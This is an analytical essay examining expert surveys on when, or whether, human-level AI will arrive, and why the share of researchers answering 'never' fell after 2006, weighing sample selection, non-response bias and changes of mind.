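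Machine learning conferences should contain more doubters than AGI meetings do, because a researcher can spend a career on speech recognition without believing that machines will ever match people at everything. The move from AGI meetings to machine learning conferences should therefore have raised the "never" share, but there is no sign that it did. At the 90 percent level, the share was 14 percent at Winter Intelligence and somewhere between 0.5 and 15 percent in the 2023 ESPAI, after allowing for the missing "never" box. This change of respondents is unlikely to have caused any decline after 2011. The earlier move from a mixed audience to people who had chosen to attend a meeting about general AI is a much more likely cause, and it coincided with most of the fall.

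### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom asked four quite different groups the same questions within about six months, so their survey is the best place to look for whether the choice of respondents affects the answers.

The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), which Müller organized. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second group had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. They wanted the field to return to general AI, and the vast majority did technical work. The third group were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), which accepts only published researchers. The fourth group (TOP100) were the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They were older than the average academic, and many were in the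 United States.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance | Highest possible "never" share at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 16% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 10% |
| EETN | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 27% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 24% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 4.1% (actual) |

Müller and Bostrom published their "never" counts only for all 170 responses together. They promised to post the raw data online, but the web page for the results, PT-AI's *ai polls*, now has only directions to their paper. The last column of the table therefore shows the highest possible share for each group, calculated as if all seven people who ticked "never" at the 50 percent level had belonged to it.

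Even these upper limits are well below 41 percent. The PT-AI group, with its theorists and its suspicion of big claims, is probably the closest of the four to the more sceptical part of the Dartmouth audience, yet at most 16 percent of its respondents could have ticked "never" at the 50 percent level. The limits are useless at the 90 percent level, because 28 people ticked "never" there, which is nearly the size of the whole TOP100 group.

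Müller and Bostrom also asked which research methods might lead to HLMI, and respondents could answer that none would. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, except on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain into a computer. If the theorists had been much more inclined than the AGI enthusiasts to think HLMI impossible, the difference might have shown up in these answers. This is weak evidence, though, since most of the people who ruled out every method probably didn't mean it literally.

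The AGI group also had a disproportionate influence on the total, making up 20 percent of the people invited but 42 percent of those who replied. The Greek association's members made up 46 percent of the people invited but only 15 percent of those who replied. The members of the PT-AI and AGI groups knew Müller and Bostrom from the conferences, which helps explain why so many of them replied.

If none of the AGI group's 72 members ticked "never", the share among the other 98 respondents was 7 percent (7 people) at the 50 percent level and 29 percent (28 people) at the 90 percent level. Including the AGI group could therefore have hidden a fair amount of mild doubt, but very little of the stronger doubt that would have led someone to vote "never" at Dartmouth.

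These calculations treat each response as coming from a different person. But a few people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once for each group.

### People who refuse to answer

Self-selection occurs in a survey when people's decision to take part is related to the answer they would give. This is less likely in a live vote than in an emailed survey. Someone at Dartmouth who thought the question was silly was already in the hall with a handset and could quickly press "never", but could have deleted an emailed invitation without answering.

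At least one prominent sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, refused to take part. Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), had been a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference. When Müller and Bostrom invited him, he answered, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and ignored the failure of all work in AI. He might well have answered "never", but his objection was to superintelligence arriving soon, and someone could hold that view while expecting human-level AI in a few centuries.

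Müller and Bostrom foresaw the problem. In their letter to the highly cited authors, they asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". After Dreyfus and most of the others declined or ignored the invitation, they chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three answered. The one from PT-AI put the 50 percent point 55 years later than that group's median, while the two from TOP100 put it 25 years earlier than theirs.

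Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but the three non-respondents who answered a personal request are too few to be strong evidence either way. The 25 who ignored the request are also the ones most likely to share Dreyfus's low opinion of the questionnaire.

A calculation is more helpful here than the follow-up. Suppose that 41 percent of all 549 people invited really held the "never" view at the 50 percent level. That would be 225 people. Seven of them replied, so the other 218 must have been among the 379 who didn't reply:

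(0.41 × 549 − 7) / 379 ≈ 58 percent

Only 4.1 percent of respondents ticked "never" at that level, so non-respondents would have had to be about 14 times as likely to hold the view. If they were three times as likely, already a strong bias, the share among all 549 would be about 10 percent.

The gap is smaller at the 90 percent level, where 28 people ticked "never". For the overall share to reach 41 percent, 52 percent of the non-respondents would have had to hold that view, about three times the share among respondents. Self-selection could conceivably produce a difference that large, but the 50 percent level is the better comparison with Dartmouth.

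The required bias looks even less likely given who the non-respondents were. About 224 of the 379 belonged to the Greek association, and Müller and Bostrom could reach them only through its mailing list. Most people ignore most mailing-list emails. Several of the PT-AI non-respondents had attended only a workshop on the web and philosophy, and may have had little interest in AI. Another 39 had been at the AGI conferences, where few people would think human-level AI impossible. If none of those 39 thought so, the required share among the remaining 340 rises to 64 percent.

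Self-selection therefore probably lowered the share of "never" answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but not nearly enough to explain the fall from 41 percent. This conclusion doesn't cover sceptics who weren't on any of the four lists.

### Authors at machine learning conferences

The surveys since 2016 have a clearer rule for who counts as an expert. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They collected about 21,800 names and reached 18,459 working email addresses. Only 15 percent of the recipients responded.

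The same kind of calculation rules out less when fewer people reply. Judging by the average answers, none of the 875 people asked to give years in 2023 answered "never" for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. For 41 percent of everyone contacted to have held that view, about 48 percent of non-respondents would have had to hold it. That is lower than the 58 percent for Müller and Bostrom's survey, but it would still mean that respondents and non-respondents had very different views on this question.

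Grace and colleagues tried to attract people who had no particular interest in the subject. They paid respondents $50 for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes, announced it in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although it linked to earlier rounds, where researchers could find out more.

Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. These are the people most likely to have seen the questions and objected. If all 492 thought there was less than a 50 percent chance that HLMI would ever arrive, including them would put the "never" share at the 50 percent level at about 15 percent at most. The other 82 percent of people contacted never opened the survey, so few of them can have been reacting to the questions, unless they remembered an earlier round.

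The team also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not.

| Characteristic | Participation | Connection with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | No significant difference reported for HLMI |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
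| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | Citations had no significant effect on HLMI dates |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | People educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner |

Senior researchers were underrepresented, but this doesn't seem to have changed the dates much. Respondents' years in the field made no significant difference either. Both comparisons divided about 200 people into four groups, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

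Where respondents studied matters more. In all three rounds, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Because fewer people in Asia responded, the published dates are probably a little too late, but correcting for this would move the 2023 date by only about a year. The difference is more important for comparisons over time, because a field that recruits more people educated in Asia will report earlier dates even if nobody changes their mind. The "never" share could fall in the same way.

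Adding three conferences and a journal in 2023 made little difference to the forecasts. People who had published at the two original conferences gave dates that differed from those of other respondents by about three months for HLMI and six years for full automation of labor. The 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 therefore can't be due to the new venues.

None of these checks can show whether people declined the survey because of their views on human-level AI. They can show whether too few women or highly cited researchers took part, and whether those groups give different dates. But two professors with the same citation count, background and employer may disagree completely about whether human-level AI is possible. If the one who thinks it impossible deletes the invitation, the sample will still look representative.

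### Objections to the sample

Some researchers declined to take the 2023 survey, and a few explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some included an instruction to assume that HLMI will eventually be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. The instruction applied to questions about the effects of HLMI, so respondents could still answer "never" about its arrival. But it could easily have annoyed the people who would have given that answer.

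Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to take the survey, as she generally does with requests for work from strangers. She suspected that surveys like this attract junior people with fewer emails to answer and people keen to be heard. She also pointed out that the survey team had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Nobody knows whether researchers at those conferences would answer "never" more often.

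In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that 15 percent is a normal response rate for a survey of this size, and noted that another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4 percent. She also argued that few people can have dropped out in protest, because 95 percent of the 2023 respondents reached the end and, on average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. In her view, enthusiasts can't have dominated the survey either, since only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She did not address the point about ethics conferences.

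These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers inflated the results. They give weaker support for the "never" share, because Grace was mainly defending a median, the 5 percent chance that the middle respondent gave to human extinction or something similarly bad. Missing a small group of respondents hardly changes a median, but it can erase a small "never" share. If doubters made up 5 percent of the field in 2023 and none of them responded, the survey would have recorded a "never" share of zero, while the median would have stayed almost the same.

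Skip rates were low on average but varied by question. The most skipped question asked how many years it would take until machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and almost 10 percent of those who saw it gave no answer. Some of them may have doubted that it would ever happen. Dropping out was more common in the previous round, in 2022, when only 73 percent of respondents finished. This makes the ceiling on that year's "never" share somewhat less certain.

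AI Impacts has a little direct evidence about why people decline its survey. Its fourth round, in 2024, included a link for people to explain why they didn't want to take part. AI Impacts had not yet published that round's results when the FAQ appeared. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 used the link, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions. One was worried about the survey being used to argue for slowing AI down, and the other about long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. Neither reason implies that human-level AI is impossible.

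Grace thinks that opinions could account for about 10 percent of refusals, but considers even that unlikely. If 10 percent of the 2023 non-respondents had refused because of their opinions, and all of them believed human-level AI would never arrive, they would make up about 8.5 percent of everyone contacted. Missing them would be a serious error in a survey that recorded almost no "never" answers, but 8.5 percent is only about a fifth of the Dartmouth share.

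### Different people from the same field

Even a perfect sample of today's researchers would include few who were working in 2006. The median ESPAI respondent had spent five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest, so most 2023 respondents probably started their careers after the Dartmouth vote. The "never" share could therefore have fallen because sceptics retired and more hopeful people replaced them.

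The 2023 survey found no significant difference between the dates that the longest-serving researchers and newcomers predicted for HLMI. This counts against the idea that new recruits made the field more optimistic, because the veterans should then have been more doubtful. However, the comparison was small and could include only veterans still publishing at the leading conferences. Older researchers who doubted AI may have left the field before they could be surveyed.

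## Whether researchers changed their minds

Since 2016, pollsters have repeated questions about AI's future, both to the same people and to new people in the same field. None of those questions offered "never" as an answer, so the evidence consists of dates, probabilities and ratings.

### The same researchers in 2016 and 2019

In 2019 *Forecasting AI Progress* contacted all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. Its team knew of no earlier follow-up with the respondents of an AI forecasting survey. Eighty-four people replied, and 49 gave usable answers that the team could match to their earlier ones. The follow-up used the same definition of HLMI and the same form of question as in 2016.

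The group's date for a 10 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2037 to 2042, its date for a 50 percent chance from 2062 to 2076, and its date for a 90 percent chance from 2105 to 2134. These changes are not statistically significant, since a shift this large would appear about one time in ten even if overall opinion had stayed the same.

The later dates came almost entirely from the people who gave chances.

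| Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance (median of 27 people) | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (average of 22 people) | 9% | 5% |
| Chance within 20 years | 21% | 11% |
| Chance within 40 years | 42% | 25% |

Among the 27 researchers who gave years, the answers show no overall change (p = 0.86). The median wait for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI fell by seven years, but about three years of that drop were the time that passed between the surveys.

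The 22 researchers who gave chances of HLMI arriving within set periods became more doubtful between 2016 and 2019 (p = 0.03). Their average chances fell by almost half, even though someone whose view hadn't changed should have given slightly higher chances in 2019, since each period ended three years later. One result of 0.03 out of two tests is weak evidence, and these researchers could not answer "never". But the average chance they left for HLMI arriving after 40 years or not at all rose from 58 to 75 percent, whereas a decline in "never" would lead us to expect a fall.

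It is unclear what the team did with anyone who typed "never" in 2019. The team may have treated the answer as unintelligible text, which it excluded from the new participants' responses. It kept very large numbers, and the published results include a new participant's answer of 60,000 years for a 90 percent chance that machines will routinely prove publishable theorems. Such answers have little effect on the headline dates because the team took the median of the numbers that describe each person's curve.

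Judging by the averages, at least one person may have moved away from "never". In 2016 the 27 people gave an average of 11,315 years for a 90 percent chance of HLMI, or about 305,000 years in total. In 2019 the same people gave an average of 625 years, or about 17,000 in total. So at least one of them must have answered more than 11,000 years in 2016, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues would have counted as "never", and at least one must have cut their answer by more than 10,000 years. The simplest explanation is that one person wrote about 300,000 years in 2016 and something far smaller in 2019.

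That may not be a change of mind, because the new answer could still have been over 5,000 years. Someone who answers 300,000 years and then, three years later, 10,000 years may have meant "never" both times.

The panel is also too small to show much about a rare answer. If one in ten researchers had stopped answering "never" between 2016 and 2019, we would expect only about three of them among the panel's 27 members.

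### Nine months on the LEAP panel

LEAP has far more matched participants, but they answered a different question. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity is one of the century (level 8), agriculture is one of the millennium (level 9) and the rise of humans is level 10. Each panelist spread 100 percent across the levels.

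Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely grew from 38 to 53 percent.

About 74 percent of researchers stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15 percent (roughly 40 people) rose by more than a level and 11 percent (roughly 29) fell by more than a level. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between rises and falls about one time in five. The averages are better evidence of a shift than these large individual moves.

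The question has little to do with whether human-level AI will ever arrive. Electricity changed nearly everything people do without matching human intelligence, so someone certain that machines never will could still rate AI at level 8 or even 9. The same survey included a question about AGI, but the institute reports no earlier answers to it from the same people. LEAP does show that a panel of experts can become more impressed with AI within nine months, so beliefs on the subject aren't fixed.

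### The same question, new respondents

Researchers answered the same HLMI question in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. The date by which they gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving was 2061 in the first round, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. The team behind the 2019 survey recalculated the 2016 answers with its own method and got 2058, which was not significantly different from the 2060 it got from new respondents in 2019. The expected date therefore seems to have barely changed from 2016 to 2022 and then to have moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

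To check whether the jump could be due to chance, Grace and colleagues applied Yuen's test to the answers of people who gave years. The test compares averages after removing the most extreme answers at both ends, usually the top and bottom fifth. The average wait for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years (p = .0001). The time between the surveys accounts for a little over one of those years, which leaves a drop of about 11 years.

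The respondents who gave probabilities also appear to have moved toward earlier dates. In 2023, they gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 34 years, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022, even though respondents who give probabilities usually sound more doubtful. The conferences added in 2023 barely affected the date, so most of the jump most likely happened because researchers changed their minds.

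Between 2022 and 2023, the average predicted wait until automation fell by 32 years for the occupation that each respondent had named as one of the last to be automated, although the interval is wide, from about 5 to 59 years. For the job of AI researcher, it fell by 22 years. If experts answer "never" because they are thinking of whatever is hardest for machines, these questions are probably a better guide to those answers than the HLMI date.

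Opinion has not become steadily more optimistic. The date for a 10 percent chance of HLMI was 2025 in the first ESPAI in 2016, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. Of the 18 tasks that the first survey asked about, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, 15 had later forecasts by the recent rounds.

There are also signs that views have shifted since 2023. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, concluded that company leaders, AI researchers and three groups of forecasters had all shortened their estimates in recent years. In 2020, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that AGI was about 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, though that was two years later than it had been a year before. People join and leave the site all the time, so a change in the median doesn't necessarily mean that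 anyone changed their mind.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, later compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters had been further off. Researchers who had given dates therefore had a good reason to bring them forward.

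### Why earlier dates needn't mean fewer "never" answers

Suppose 90 of 100 researchers give a date for human-level AI and ten say "never". If all 90 move their dates 13 years earlier, the median date also moves 13 years earlier, but ten people still say "never".

The "never" share can also fall while the median stays the same. If the 90 keep their dates and nine of the ten sceptics change their answer to the year 2200, the "never" share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. A median earlier than 2200 doesn't change, because the nine new answers are still later than it. ESPAI averages curves instead of taking a median, but the result is much the same if the former sceptics see almost no chance of HLMI in the next few decades.

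The test for the 2023 jump has the same limitation. It drops the most extreme answers, which excludes people who typed "never" or an enormous number. This is sensible for comparing typical forecasts, but it means the very small p-value applies only to researchers who already expected HLMI.

By then the share was also already too small to fall much. Only about four of the 875 people who gave years in 2023 seem to have typed "never". Even if the 2022 share had been several times higher, which nobody has reported, the change would have been tiny compared with the drop after Dartmouth.

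Impressive results on particular tasks don't seem to directly change beliefs about human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant correlation between researchers' dates for HLMI and their dates for individual milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur or assembling any LEGO set. A researcher could expect machines to pass many such tests soon and still put HLMI centuries away. The lack of a correlation may partly reflect noise, because each person forecast only three milestones, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that every surprising new system leads some researchers who said "never" to give a date.

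### The fall came before the change in dates

The order of events counts against a change of mind as the main cause of the decline. In 2006, 41 percent of the Dartmouth voters said "never". By 2012–13, only 4.1 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, the closest match to the Dartmouth question. The first clear change in researchers' expected dates in a repeated survey came a decade later, between 2022 and 2023. That change followed ChatGPT's release and came too late to explain the earlier fall.

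This argument has a large gap because no survey asked the same question twice between 2006 and 2012, so researchers could have changed their minds in those years without anyone measuring it. The argument also uses predicted arrival dates as evidence about "never" answers, but the two can change independently. In principle, sceptics could have been giving up "never" from 2016 to 2022 while the predicted dates stayed the same.

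For persuasion alone to cut the "never" share from 41 to 4.1 percent, nine out of ten of those voters would have had to change their minds in about six years. Everyone else would have had to become more optimistic too, because only 19 percent of the Dartmouth voters expected success by 2056, while Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2040.

It is hard to see what would have persuaded them. Those years saw some impressive demonstrations, including driverless cars that completed a course with traffic in a 2007 DARPA contest. But the best-known one, IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was broadcast in February 2011, a month after the Winter Intelligence respondents had filled in their forms. Only 6 percent of those respondents answered "never" at the 50 percent level.

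Differences in who was surveyed and in the machine the surveys described explain the early drop more easily than persuasion does, because both certainly changed. Persuasion is possible, but it would imply an odd pattern in which researchers changed their minds dramatically during a fairly quiet period, then barely moved their predicted dates from 2016 to 2022, when deep learning was producing one striking result after another.

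A researcher could still collect a little evidence by asking the surviving Dartmouth speakers how they voted and what they would answer now. Few people will accurately remember a handset vote from 20 years ago, but it would be useful to hear from any who recall answering "never" and now think they were wrong.

### Public changes of mind

Most of the well-known researchers who have publicly revised their views since 2023 used to think human-level AI was far off and now expect it soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at AI@50, told The New York Times in 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. It is unknown whether he voted at Dartmouth, or how.

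The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter came closer to giving up "never". In a 2023 interview he said recent systems had shaken his beliefs about the human mind. But he also said he had always thought computers could rival human intelligence in principle, and the goal had seemed too distant to worry about. On a form like the one at Dartmouth, his earlier view would have fit "more than 50 years".

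There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of an AI researcher who publicly maintained that human-level AI would never arrive and later gave a date for it. This is only weak evidence that such changes are rare, because most "never" answers come from anonymous surveys, and respondents who change their minds have no reason to announce it. The few researchers who defended "never" in print have their reputations tied to that view, so they are probably the least likely to change their minds.

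### People who still defend "never"

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend the strongest version of the claim that human-level AI will never arrive in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that it is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say human intelligence is an ability of the brain and nervous system, a complex system that constantly interacts with its surroundings and keeps changing how it behaves. In their view, nobody can write equations that describe such a system well enough for a computer to run them, and learning from data doesn't solve the problem because a system that keeps changing never produces a sample that represents what it will do next.

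The main reply is that a machine doesn't need to model the brain to do what the brain does, just as aircraft designers didn't need equations describing a bird. Language models already hold long conversations without a model of any speaker's nervous system, and they cope reasonably well with sentences nobody has written before. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this works only in situations similar enough to the training data, while people also handle truly new ones. That claim is more modest and depends on how far machines can generalize, which experiments can test. Their argument is most persuasive against the 2006 wording, since a machine that simulates every aspect of human intelligence arguably does have to reproduce the system they describe.

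In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody could build a thinking machine by having it learn from data, because the computation required would be far too large. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so they don't claim that such a machine is impossible in principle.

Their proof starts with an imaginary engineer in very favourable conditions. The engineer can draw as many examples as they like of what people do in different situations, and has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person would noticeably more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues show that any efficient method for always finding such a program, when one exists, could also solve a problem from a class that computer scientists widely believe has no efficient solution. If that belief is right, the engineer's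 work grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. The researchers conclude that the AI systems people build in the near future will be at best "decoys" of human thought.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024 that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that learning is infeasible if the examples of behaviour can follow any pattern at all, including patterns designed to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour follows one particular, highly structured pattern, which a learning system may be well suited to learn. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many cities is infeasible in the worst case, yet delivery companies routinely find very good routes. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show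 that learning it is among the hard cases.

This reply shows only that the proof leaves open whether human-level AI is feasible. Behaving as a person would is also different from doing a job as well as a person. ESPAI's definition of HLMI requires only that machines do the work well and cheaply, so even if a proof about imitating people were sound, a researcher could still give a date for HLMI.

Landgrebe and Smith would presumably answer "never" at every probability level, and van Rooij and colleagues probably would too if the question were about a machine that learns to think like a person. But philosophers and cognitive scientists seldom publish at the machine learning conferences where ESPAI finds its respondents, so this view could be as common in those fields as it was in 2006 and still not appear in the survey.
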